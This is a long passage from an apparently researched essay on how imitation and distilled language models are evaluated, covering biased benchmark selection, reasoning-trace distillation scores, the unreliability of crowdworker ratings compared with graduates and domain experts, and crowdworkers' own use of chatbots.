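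Choosing questions because certain models failed them biases a test against those models. For SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. GPT-4o then scored 3.5 points lower than on the original SimpleQA, and two newer Claude models scored about 4 points lower, as one would expect if the selection put those model families at a disadvantage. If GPT-4o is the teacher, its score is probably too low, which makes the gap between it and the imitation model look smaller than it is. For FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open-weight models had failed. An imitation model built on one of those five would start from a base score near zero, and some of its later improvement could be due to chance.

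These tests may also be too hard for a small imitation model. Even GPT-5 Nano, the smallest model in its family, scored only 14.4 on SimpleQA Verified. If a base model scores 3 and its imitation model 5, an older, easier test will be more informative. The best test is one on which neither the base model nor the teacher scores close to 0 or 100.

### Models trained on reasoning traces

Imitation data now often includes reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, including its plans, checks and corrections. In January 2025 DeepSeek released several small models that it had trained on the outputs of its R1 model. The scores in this table are DeepSeek's own.

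| Model | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | MATH-500 (maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |

The 14-billion-parameter model came close in mathematics to its teacher, R1, which scored 79.8 on AIME and 97.3 on MATH-500. AIME has only 30 problems, so the ten-point gap between the two models on that test amounts to three problems. The smallest model beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but was well behind it in science and programming.

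Independent scores for the 32-billion-parameter version are similarly uneven. According to Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B* page, it scored 56% on a mock version of AIME, against 8% for an Anthropic model from October 2024. The Anthropic model led by 59% to 46% on LiveBench, a mixed set of tasks, and by 33% to 20% on a set of games. *When Does Reasoning Matter?* (2025) reports a similar pattern. The gains from reasoning traces were largest on open-ended tasks and problems that need a lot of reasoning, and small or inconsistent on general multiple-choice tests.

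Mathematics scores may also overstate what a small model has learned. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) tests models on many variations of simple word problems, and its later versions include distilled models. Most of the larger distilled models got 40% to 60% right, matching or beating R1, but the smaller ones stayed below 20%, like ordinary models that had not been distilled.

DeepSeek's table has no factual-recall test for the distilled models, so it omits the ability that the Berkeley study found weakest. The main R1 results show that one model can be better than another at mathematics but worse at factual recall. OpenAI's small reasoning model, o1-mini, scored 63.6 on AIME, far above GPT-4o's 9.3, but 40.3 on a Chinese version of SimpleQA, where GPT-4o scored 58.7. That comparison does not involve imitation, so it is only indirect evidence about the distilled models.

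### Whether these models copy only a style

In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) tested whether the gains come from the style of the traces. Successful R1 traces are full of phrases that mark a change of direction, such as "Wait", "What if" and "Let me check". The researchers built two training sets of about 18,000 traces each, one from R1 and one from GPT-4o. GPT-4o was not trained to reason at length, but it was prompted to use the same stages and phrases. Models trained on its traces did nearly as well as those trained on R1's, and sometimes equally well. Training on either set more than tripled the AIME score of one 8-billion-parameter model.

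This comparison doesn't fully support the paper's title. Lippmann and Yang discarded traces with wrong answers from both sets, so GPT-4o's traces contained correct solutions as well as the right phrases. The result shows that the solutions need not come from R1, but not that their content is unimportant. A further experiment gives stronger evidence for the title, because traces that deliberately led to wrong answers still raised scores above the base model's.

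Later papers report similar results. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that training models on traces that all ended in a wrong answer improved their reasoning, sometimes more than training on solutions written by people. The paper notes that many such traces contain mostly valid steps. One trace in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) includes the key step, that most terms in a long product cancel out, but starts the product at the wrong term. A student can learn the method from that trace without learning the mistake.

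"Style" therefore means something different here than in the Berkeley study. A list or a confident tone makes an answer look better without making it more correct. A model that writes "Let me check" and then does check will sometimes find its mistake, so copying this habit can make its answers more correct. But this works only if the model can tell a right step from a wrong one, and checking can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as Mohammed Racim's birth date.

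Some evidence suggests that the copying is shallow even within reasoning. The study *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared the length of models' traces with the time people needed for the same problems. The correlation was 0.64 in the teacher models and much weaker in the distilled models. The distilled models still averaged 90% correct over six tasks, so they had learned to solve the problems without learning which ones need more work. A long trace from such a model is therefore not good evidence that it reasoned carefully.

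Other results point to deeper changes. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* reports that distilled models represent activities such as self-reflection differently from their base models. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) examines a related method in which the student writes its own attempts and the teacher corrects them. Students trained only on short English mathematics problems came close to the teacher's level on Chinese problems and longer problems, but mainly when teacher and student had the same origin. A stronger teacher of different origin helped less. So training data coverage is a useful guide to where a gap will appear, but skills can spread beyond what the data covers.

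An evaluator with access to the teacher's traces can test this more directly. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gives the student the first part of a correct trace and has it complete the rest many times. If the student rarely reaches the right answer, it cannot use those steps, however well it reproduces their wording.

### What tests miss

A model asked how much paracetamol is safe might give the correct daily maximum for a healthy adult. That answer would pass a recall test, but a doctor would notice that it mentions neither liver disease nor the fact that many cold remedies contain the same drug.

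Test makers have tried to catch omissions. In FACTS Multimodal, people list the essential facts for each question in advance, and an answer counts as accurate only if it covers them and contradicts nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts more often than GPT-5 (68% against 60%) but also contradicted the facts more often. In FACTS Grounding, a separate check removes answers that are true but useless, such as the reply that a company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" when the user had asked what the challenges were.

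Such checks work only for omissions that somebody thought of beforehand. The instructions for writing the Grounding prompts also discouraged requests that need expert knowledge or creativity, although a specialist's reading is most valuable for those requests. There is no reference answer for which of two correct treatments to mention first, or whether a tenant should see a lawyer before writing to the landlord. These are matters of judgement, and only a rater who knows the field can say which model handled them better.

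## What crowdworkers miss

Gudibande and colleagues inferred that crowdworkers had missed factual errors in the imitation models' answers, but did not measure how many. Other researchers have tested crowdworkers on texts with known faults, which the researchers had usually planted or found by checking the texts themselves. These crowdworkers responded to an answer's length, grammar and tone, but often not to its false statements. None of these studies compared an imitation model with its teacher, so although they show how such a comparison can go wrong, they don't measure the error in the ratings Gudibande and colleagues collected.

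### Answers with planted errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance: Evaluation Biases for Large Language Models*, planted errors in answers to 40 general questions, such as "What are the most effective ways to deal with stress?" They chose these from the Vicuna team's 80 questions, leaving out mathematics, programming and estimation, which need expertise, and creative writing and role play, where judgements are more subjective.

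GPT-4 answered each question in six ways: correctly, with one minor factual error, with several minor errors, with several major errors, with spelling mistakes and with grammatical mistakes. It wrote a long version of each, about 100 words, and a short one of about 50, which made 12 answers per question. Minor errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers, and major ones were false facts and bad advice. Wu and Aji read every answer and edited those in which GPT-4 had not made the mistakes they wanted.

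Mechanical Turk workers compared 12 kinds of answer in pairs on 40 questions. Each of the 66 pairs appeared in both orders for every question, which gave 5,280 comparisons. The 377 workers made about 14 comparisons each and did not know where the answers came from. After a compulsory 20-second wait, they could pick either answer or declare a tie.

Twenty people whom the paper calls experts judged 200 of the same comparisons, ten each, in about 20 minutes. They all had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not specialists in the subjects of the questions, so "graduates" describes them better.

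### From Elo ratings to win rates

Wu and Aji summarized the verdicts as Elo ratings, a system first used for chess players. Each kind of answer counts as a player and starts with a rating of 1000. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After each comparison, A's rating changes according to its actual score S_A:

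new R_A = R_A + 32 × (S_A − E_A).

When two players are both rated 1000, each has an expected score of 0.5, so the winner rises to 1016 and the loser falls to 984. A player rated 1000 has an expected score of only 0.09 against one rated 1400, and gains 29 points by winning. Because the final ratings depend on the order of the comparisons, Wu and Aji repeated the calculation 10,000 times in random orders.

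Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful, and the first formula converts it into an expected score. The last two columns of this table show that conversion for the long correct answer against each of the others.

| Answer | Crowd rating | Graduates' rating | Expected score of the long correct answer (crowd) | Expected score of the long correct answer (graduates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
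| Long, correct | 1091 | 1162 | | |
| Long, one minor error | 1074 | 1137 | 52% | 54% |
| Long, several minor errors | 1032 | 1024 | 58% | 69% |
| Long, several major errors | 1025 | 892 | 59% | 83% |
| Long, spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 57% | 53% |
| Long, grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 61% | 58% |
| Short, correct | 970 | 1029 | 67% | 68% |
| Short, several major errors | 937 | 832 | 71% | 87% |

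Several major factual errors lowered a long answer's score by 270 points with the graduates but only 66 with the crowdworkers. Crowdworkers penalized bad grammar slightly more than such errors. They also rated the long answer with major errors (1025) above the short correct one (970), while the graduates clearly preferred the short one.

Crowdworkers and graduates both preferred longer answers, although Wu and Aji found that graduates favoured length the least of all the judges across all comparisons. When both answers were correct, the longer one had almost the same expected score with crowdworkers (67%) as with graduates (68%). The two groups differed much more in how they treated major falsehoods.

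An expected score of 59% could come from 40 wins, 38 ties and 22 losses in 100 comparisons. The answers with several major errors would then be "equal or better" 60% of the time, with 38 ties and 22 wins. The Berkeley crowdworkers' figure of about 70% is therefore weaker evidence of equal quality than it seems, although the two studies used different answers and probably had different shares of ties.

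The graduates' figures are less certain. They made 200 comparisons across 66 pairs, so they saw any two kinds of answer together only about three times. The 83% is calculated from the ratings, not from a count of direct wins. Chance could easily shift a rating by tens of points, so the small differences in the graduates' column mean little, but the 270-point gap is too large to explain this way.

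### Inattention, ignorance or guessing

One possible explanation is that many crowdworkers clicked at random. A formula from Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, helps to check this. They assume that a rater makes an informed judgement with probability q and otherwise flips a coin:

P(rater prefers A) = q × P(an informed rater prefers A) + (1 − q) × ½.

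The crowdworkers applied a fairly consistent standard in which false statements counted for little. Random clicking alone does not explain their verdicts. If informed crowdworkers judged like the graduates, the fall from 83% to 59% would require a q of about 0.29, which means that seven verdicts in ten were coin flips. That much guessing would also have reduced the crowd's preference for long correct answers over short ones from 68% to about 55%, but it was 67%.

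Lack of knowledge, too, is only a partial explanation. One of the planted answers about stress recommends ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. A reader could doubt this advice without medical training. Wu and Aji do not report how raters voted on this answer, but they chose all the questions to be easy for the general public. So crowdworkers probably knew enough to catch some of the errors they missed, but would have needed to read more carefully or stop to check. By contrast, careful reading alone would not have revealed most of the errors in the Berkeley study's REINFORCE answer.

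The crowdworkers did notice some errors. They rated the long correct answer highest of all 12 answers, and their ratings of the long answers fell steadily as the errors became more numerous and serious. A crowd can rank models correctly given thousands of comparisons and answers of equal length. But it is much worse at showing how large the gap between models is, and a claim of near parity depends on the size of that gap.

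Crowdworkers and graduates agreed on individual verdicts barely more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08. The graduates' kappa with GPT-4 was only 0.09, although both rated answers with major errors far below correct ones. Individual verdicts are noisy and include many ties, and the patterns appear only in the averages. Wu and Aji do not report how well crowdworkers agreed with each other, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from the difference between the groups.

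A second round tested whether raters had noticed the errors but cared more about other qualities, by asking for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. GPT-4's overall verdicts had put long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones, with Elo ratings of 1206 and 1096, but its accuracy verdicts reversed the order, with ratings of 993 and 1158. Crowdworkers barely separated correct answers from wrong ones even on accuracy. Their verdicts gave short answers with several major errors a rating of 955 and short correct ones 963, which is an expected score of 51% for the correct answers. If they had noticed the errors and merely given them little weight, a direct question about accuracy should have produced a larger gap.

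### Factual errors and overall scores

Planted errors might be unusual in some way, so it is useful to know what crowdworkers do with errors that models make on their own. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, collected summaries of news articles, product descriptions and how-to guides from four language models, and added reference texts. One group of crowdworkers on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked. A different group marked whether it contained any of ten types of error:

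- harmful content
- poor grammar or spelling
- claims to be a person or to do things a chatbot cannot do
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misrepresentation of the request
- self-contradiction

The researchers then estimated how much each error type lowered the overall score:

overall score ≈ b − (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀),

where b is the expected score of a text without errors, each e is 1 if the text contains that type of error and 0 if not, and each w is the number of points it costs. They used lasso regression, which sets weak weights to exactly zero. Six types kept a weight. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and misrepresentation of the request had much smaller ones. The four types that dropped out were also the rarest, so the result does not show that raters are indifferent to harmful content, for example.

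Factual errors had little weight in the scores, perhaps because the people scoring the texts didn't notice them or didn't mind them. The error marks also came from crowdworkers. If those marks were often wrong, the regression would underestimate how much a factual error lowers a score, because many texts in its "no error" group would contain one.

The crowdworkers' marks were often wrong. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues had models answer under different hidden instructions. One told the model to sound cautious and uncertain, another to sound authoritative and persuasive. The researchers checked 300 answers themselves and compared their findings with the crowdworkers' marks.

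| Instruction to the model | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | Answers with a factual error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None about tone or complexity | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Without an instruction about tone, crowdworkers reported about one factual error for every five that the researchers found. They reported one for every eleven when the tone was authoritative, and more than one for every two when it was cautious. Crowdworkers therefore thought the cautious answers were the least accurate, while the researchers found them the most accurate. Hosking and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

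The researchers' percentages are based on roughly 60 answers per instruction, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only a few answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they describe their annotations as not strictly unbiased. But these problems are unlikely to explain an undercount this large.

Majority voting may also have hidden some errors that raters caught. In the first experiment, four crowdworkers marked each text and the majority decided, with an even split counting as half an error. The second used a similar procedure. If each rater independently noticed 30% of errors, this rule would count only about 22% of them. Majority voting makes sense when raters make random mistakes, but when only one rater reports a factual error, that rater may be the only one who checked. Evaluators should therefore keep individual marks and have someone verify any error that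 even one rater reports.

The crowdworkers were told to check facts using Wikipedia or Google. But they were paid £0.60 per pair of answers, and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour. That implies less than three minutes per pair, which is not long enough to check two answers thoroughly. Allowing raters to search will not help much unless the pay and schedule give them time to do it.

### How a confident tone helps a copy

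An imitation model's tone can make its errors harder to notice. In the Berkeley study, the imitation model came to sound as authoritative as ChatGPT. If crowdworkers notice fewer errors in assertive answers, such a model's ratings will rise even if it has learned no new facts.

The teacher has the same tone, but raters who miss errors equally often in both models will still underestimate the gap between them, because the imitation model makes more errors. Suppose 40% of the imitation model's answers and 15% of the teacher's contain a substantive error. If raters notice half of these errors, they will see errors in 20% and 7.5% of answers, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. If they notice one in ten, they will see errors in 4% and 1.5%, a gap of 2.5 points.

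Across all the answers, assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that raters might also find an answer more assertive because it is good, so the correlation does not establish which causes the other. The experiment with instructions is better evidence because the researchers changed the tone on purpose, but the instruction also changed the content. Models told to sound uncertain refused 24% of requests, against 3.5% without the instruction, and Hosking and colleagues left the refusals out of their main comparison.

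One of the four models, Falcon 40B Instruct, was partly an imitation model because its training data included Baize, a set of conversations that ChatGPT held with itself. Raters who gave only an overall score put Falcon first at 3.79, with MPT at 3.76. Raters who first went through the list of errors gave Falcon 3.66 and MPT 3.77. These differences are small and could be due to chance, but they are in the direction we would expect if looking for errors made raters less impressed by a fluent imitation.

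### Crowdworkers and English teachers

Seeing a good text beside a bad one can help crowdworkers notice some flaws they would otherwise miss. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, gave raters 200 short stories by Reddit users and 200 by a medium-sized GPT-2 model, written to the same prompts. The GPT-2 stories were grammatical but soon strayed from the prompt. Three crowdworkers and three English teachers rated each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability.

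| Raters | How they saw the stories | Coherence (human / GPT-2) | Relevance (human / GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | one kind only | 3.92 to 4.11 / 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 / 3.44 |
| Crowdworkers | side by side | 3.83 / 3.39 | 3.49 / 2.70 |
| Teachers | one kind at a time | 4.38 / 3.73 | 3.82 / 2.54 |

The ranges in the first row come from three groups of crowdworkers who rated the human stories on different days. GPT-2's stories looked as relevant as the human stories when compared with the lowest group's ratings. When new crowdworkers saw a human story and a GPT-2 story together, the difference in relevance grew to 0.79 points. The teachers' ratings showed an even larger difference, although they rated the two sets a week apart and did not know that a machine had written the second.

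The order might still have influenced the teachers, since they all read the human stories first. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) avoided this problem by mixing human and GPT-2 stories at random, without labels. Three other English teachers again preferred the human stories on everything but grammar.

Karpinska and colleagues attribute the crowd's improvement to calibration. Raters who see only weak stories start to grade generously, and seeing a good story alongside them makes the raters stricter again. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale, whereas most crowdworkers rated only one or two.

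Evaluations of imitation models usually apply this remedy already by showing two answers side by side. It did not solve the problem in Wu and Aji's study, where crowdworkers also saw two answers at once. A reader can tell that a story has strayed from its prompt just by reading it, but when two answers contradict each other on a fact, the comparison shows at most that one is wrong, and the reader still has to know or find out which.

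### Screening crowdworkers

The most common filter is the approval rate, the share of a worker's earlier tasks that customers accepted. Karpinska and colleagues tried four levels of screening on the human stories, from none to a 90% approval rate, 1,000 accepted tasks and a location in an English-speaking country. Average relevance scores went only from 3.66 to 3.71. Workers outside English-speaking countries gave lower scores for coherence and relevance, but approval rates made little difference. The researchers cite an estimate that 95% of workers have a rate of at least 98%, because customers rarely reject work. By that estimate, the Berkeley group's threshold of 95% would exclude almost nobody.

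Time is a better sign of effort if the evaluator measures it correctly. Mechanical Turk's clock keeps running while a worker has several tasks open. It recorded an average of 360 seconds per story for one worker, whose submissions were an average of 22 seconds apart, with a median of 13. The teachers averaged 70 seconds on human stories. On average across the experiments, 42% of ratings came from workers whose median time was under 40 seconds. Removing these workers' ratings from one day's data raised the human stories' coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33 but hardly changed their relevance score. Timing is still a limited check, because workers can wait out a minimum such as Wu and Aji's 20 seconds without reading.

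Attention checks can show that raters read the prompt and the answer, but not that they checked any facts. Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced one answer with an answer to a different prompt. In more than 97% of cases, the raters, who all had 100% approval rates, scored the misplaced answer lower. Yet workers recruited in the same way later reported only about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did.

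Crowdworkers also marked the misplaced answers as factually wrong more often, although these answers were no less accurate than others from the same model. The crowdworkers' bad overall impression of the answers seems to have affected how they judged accuracy. A good impression could likewise make answers seem more accurate, which would benefit a fluent imitation model.

Qualification tests have a mixed record. *The Next Chapter*, a 2023 study of story generation, used only Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a test of reading English stories, but the workers still disagreed widely. The researchers thought this might be partly because they had given the workers two worked examples but no detailed training.

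Evaluators need raters who notice substantive errors, and they can test for this by planting some. Before the rating starts, a specialist inserts errors into some of the answers, and the evaluator counts how many each rater notices. Some errors should be obvious to any careful reader, like the ten cups of coffee, and others should require knowledge, like the claim that REINFORCE uses several critics. A rater who finds only the obvious errors is attentive but lacks the knowledge for those prompts. The evaluator also needs unaltered answers to identify raters who object to everything.

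A test with planted errors measures a group of raters more reliably than one person. If a rater finds 6 of 10 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is about 26% to 88%. Raters who pass are also not typical of the crowd, so their verdicts are a weaker guide to what ordinary users would think.

Statistical weighting is cheaper but can make a shared bias worse. The method of Aczel and colleagues estimates each rater's reliability, q, and gives less weight to raters with a low q. A rater's q rises when their choices match the ranking inferred from everyone's choices. This works well against raters who guess. But if most raters prefer confident answers and only a few check the facts, the method may score those few as unreliable. Two of the paper's three authors disclose that they worked for a company that sells rater evaluation.

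### Crowdworkers who use language models

A crowdworker can now paste two answers into a chatbot and ask which is better. The newest figures on crowdworkers using chatbots come from surveys, not rating tasks. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute questionnaire about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025, with about 50 people on each. They suspected 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk participants of using a language model. Both groups had approval rates above 98%.

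The researchers could not confirm who had used a model, so they counted people who admitted it and people whose copying and pasting suggested it. The samples are small, and the Mechanical Turk group had other problems. For example, 41% of its participants had closely related internet addresses, which may point to coordinated accounts. Even so, the difference between the platforms is very large. The Berkeley ratings date from 2023, and repeating them on Mechanical Turk today might draw a very different group of raters.

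Prolific's low figure may not hold for every task. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023) asked 161 Prolific workers to summarize scientific abstracts and estimated that about a third had used a language model. Summarizing is laborious for people and easy for a model, so workers were probably more tempted to use one than they would be in a short questionnaire. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used a language model for open-ended questions.

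Evaluators can reduce crowdworkers' use of language models but not rule it out. In the summarizing task, asking workers directly not to use a model and showing the text as an image cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. In Xu and Malkin's study, none of the 50 Prolific participants who received such a request appeared to use one. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use to at least 27.5%, but 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

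The usual signs that a worker used a language model work less well for ratings. Xu and Malkin looked mainly for people who pasted long text into the answer boxes, but someone who picks the better of two answers has nothing to paste. An evaluator can still check for copying text and switching browser tabs, but an honest rater who looks up a fact does both. Fast completion isn't a useful sign either, because the suspected users in their survey took a median of about ten minutes, against six for the others. An evaluator can ask raters for a one-sentence reason, which gives some text to examine, and can ask afterwards whether they used a model. But in the summarizing study, only 11 of the 31 workers flagged by the strictest criteria admitted it.

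When a rater passes the task to a chatbot, the chatbot becomes an undeclared model judge. The verdicts might become more accurate, since GPT-4 penalized major errors more than crowdworkers did in 2023. But the evaluator would no longer be measuring human opinion, and would not know which model, possibly the teacher, had given the verdict or with what instructions. Xu and Malkin collected their data before software agents that can fill in a whole questionnaire were widely available, so their figures may already be too low. In their trials, such agents often answered that they were AI when asked.

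### What crowd ratings are still good for

Crowd ratings remain a reasonable way to find out what general readers like, because the readers' own taste is the standard. Crowdworkers are also good at spotting faults that are visible in the text. In Hosking and colleagues' study, agreement between raters was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa. A crowd can therefore check whether fine-tuning has taught an imitation model to stay on topic, follow a requested format and attempt reasonable requests. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* also cites older work in which the combined labels of several non-experts matched expert quality on a range of language tasks.

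Hiring crowdworkers instead of experts sometimes saves less money than it appears to. Karpinska and colleagues paid crowdworkers $144 to rate 200 stories, English teachers they knew $187.50, and English teachers they hired on a freelance platform $262.50. Specialists in medicine or law are harder to find than English teachers, so the difference would be greater for technical prompts.

Collecting more crowd ratings reduces random noise but doesn't help with errors that crowdworkers tend to miss. A hundred thousand comparisons like Wu and Aji's would estimate the crowd's 59% more precisely, but would not move it towards the graduates' 83%. Crowd ratings can still be informative about errors when an evaluator compares them with a careful check of the same answers. If crowdworkers like an answer that contains a serious mistake, ordinary users are likely to miss the mistake too.

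## When domain experts change the verdict, and when they do not settle it

None of the studies of imitation models described so far showed the same answers to both crowdworkers and subject experts, so the case for using experts rests on neighbouring fields, mainly translation and fiction. Professionals there overturned some verdicts, but translators did so only when they read whole articles, and creative writers ended up preferring the machine's text.

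### Translation and the claim of human parity

In 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators. Bilingual crowdworkers had scored single sentences from 0 to 100, and the average scores of the human and machine translations did not differ significantly, which is how the team defined parity. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) retested the claim on translations that Hassan's team had released.

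Professional translators, who had almost 14 years' experience on average, replaced the crowdworkers. They compared the human and machine versions and picked the better one or declared a tie, instead of scoring one translation at a time. They did this for single sentences and for whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences. Four translators saw the Chinese original and judged which version conveyed its meaning better (adequacy). Four others, all native speakers of English, saw only the translations and judged which was better English (fluency).

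| Question | Text shown | Preferred human | Preferred machine | Human share, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | single sentences | 86 | 103 | 46% |
| Adequacy | whole articles | 104 | 74 | 58% |
| Fluency | single sentences | 106 | 66 | 62% |
| Fluency | whole articles | 99 | 44 | 69% |

Professionals who judged the adequacy of single sentences also found no gap between the machine and human translations. They leaned slightly towards the machine, though chance could easily explain that. They preferred the human translations only when they read whole articles, where the errors showed, so expertise alone was not enough to change the crowd's verdict on adequacy.

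One article was about an app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. A rater who sees only one sentence may accept the name in it, but a rater who reads the whole article sees three names for the same app. The system translated each sentence separately, so it could not keep the name consistent.

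The researchers were surprised that the fluency raters preferred the human version even in single sentences. They suggest that the machine followed the Chinese wording closely and that most of the adequacy raters, as native speakers of Chinese, may have found literal translations more natural. If so, the knowledge of Chinese that these raters needed to judge meaning also made them more lenient.

In the study by Läubli and colleagues, agreement between the translators was low, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.13 and 0.32. The researchers also changed the raters, the rating format and the amount of text simultaneously, so their results do not show how crowdworkers would have rated whole articles, which they recommend testing.

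Yvette Graham and colleagues had earlier concluded, in 2017, that crowdworkers could evaluate translation systems without experts if the quality control was good. But they had used systems from 2012, whose errors were probably easier to spot, and their "experts" were computational linguists who built translation systems, not translators. Antonio Toral and colleagues, who studied the question at the same time as Läubli's group, also stressed the importance of professional translators. In later work, such as *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professionals marked individual errors instead of giving only an overall verdict.

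Experts who rate an imitation model can be misled in the same way if they see too little. The model might give one figure in its first reply and a different one in its fourth, and an expert who sees only one reply would miss the contradiction. If the user supplied a contract or a laboratory report, the expert needs to see that too. If experts find parity, their verdict is therefore convincing only if they saw everything they needed to find a gap.

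### Fiction before and after fine-tuning

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, gave experts and general readers the same pairs of texts. Their fine-tuned models imitated human authors rather than a stronger model, so they are not imitation models like Alpaca or Vicuna. But the study shows that fine-tuning can affect the two groups' verdicts differently.

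The experts were 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. They wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each author they received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style and a summary of what the passage should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompts.

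The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages, had GPT-4o summarize each passage, and trained the model to turn each summary back into the passage. They excluded the original passages that the writers and models had to recreate.

The same 28 writers then judged the results, though never their own work, as did 516 college-educated readers from Prolific. Each reader saw one human and one AI passage, unlabeled and in random order. In some comparisons, readers had to choose the better-written passage. In others, they had to choose the one closer to the author's style, with a passage by the author for reference. The table gives the estimated probability that a reader chose the AI passage.

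| AI passage | Style, MFA writers | Style, general readers | Quality, MFA writers | Quality, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 29% | 51% | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned model | 74% | 80% | 58% | 70% |

The top row is calculated from the paper's odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If p is the probability that a reader picks the AI passage, the odds of picking it are p/(1 − p) and the odds of picking the human passage are (1 − p)/p. The paper divides the first by the second, so

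odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))².

For style, the MFA writers' odds ratio after fine-tuning was 8.16. This corresponds to a 0.74 probability of choosing the AI passage, so they picked it almost three times as often as the human one, not eight times. Against the prompted models, the experts picked the human passage only about two and a half to three times as often, though the paper likewise describes this preference as six- to eightfold.

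General readers preferred the prompted models' passages on quality slightly more than half the time, while MFA writers preferred them only about a quarter of the time. General readers may reward smooth prose and overlook faults that specialists notice, which would explain the difference.

After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages. The experts' preferences changed more, moving 31 percentage points on quality and 45 on style. Their preference on quality was still modest, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 63%. So experts are not always harder on a fine-tuned model than general readers are on an ordinary one, and an evaluator shouldn't hire them expecting them to find a gap.

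Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report the same experiment with 131 general readers and a majority vote on each pair, so their paper is not independent confirmation. The experts' preference for human quality over the prompted models is 83% there instead of 73%, mainly because of the voting. If three readers each pick the human passage 73% of the time and judge independently, it will win a majority in about 82% of pairs. A majority vote from one panel is therefore not comparable with individual verdicts from another.

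The two papers also seem to disagree about whether experts and general readers still differed after fine-tuning. The 2026 paper finds no significant difference over 90 majority votes per group. The 2025 paper analyses 4,320 individual judgements of the fine-tuned passages and finds that general readers favoured the AI by a wider margin than experts did. The larger analysis is more informative because a small sample can easily miss a difference of this size.

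#### What the experts noticed

When explaining their choices, general readers often praised a passage because it flowed well or was easy to follow. MFA writers gave longer reasons and more often quoted particular lines. One general reader objected to the "unbearably long" sentences in a passage written in the style of David Foster Wallace. Wallace is known for very long sentences, so a good imitation should contain some.

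The prompted models' faults included clichés. An automatic detector identified 97% of their passages as AI-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned models' passages. MFA writers were less likely to choose prompted passages that the detector rated as more typical of AI, while general readers' choices hardly varied with the rating. The density of clichés statistically accounted for about 16% of the experts' aversion before fine-tuning and almost none afterwards. Fine-tuning apparently removed some of the faults that experts could see.

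The experts agreed with each other much more than the general readers did. Kappa for quality among MFA writers was 0.41 with the prompted models and 0.67 with the fine-tuned ones, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 among general readers. The kappa of 0.67 means that the experts largely agreed on which pairs the model had won and which it had lost, so their 58% is not a sign that they could hardly tell the passages apart. When experts give an imitation model and its teacher about equal numbers of wins, an evaluator should likewise check whether they agreed on individual pairs. If they did, the models may have different strengths.

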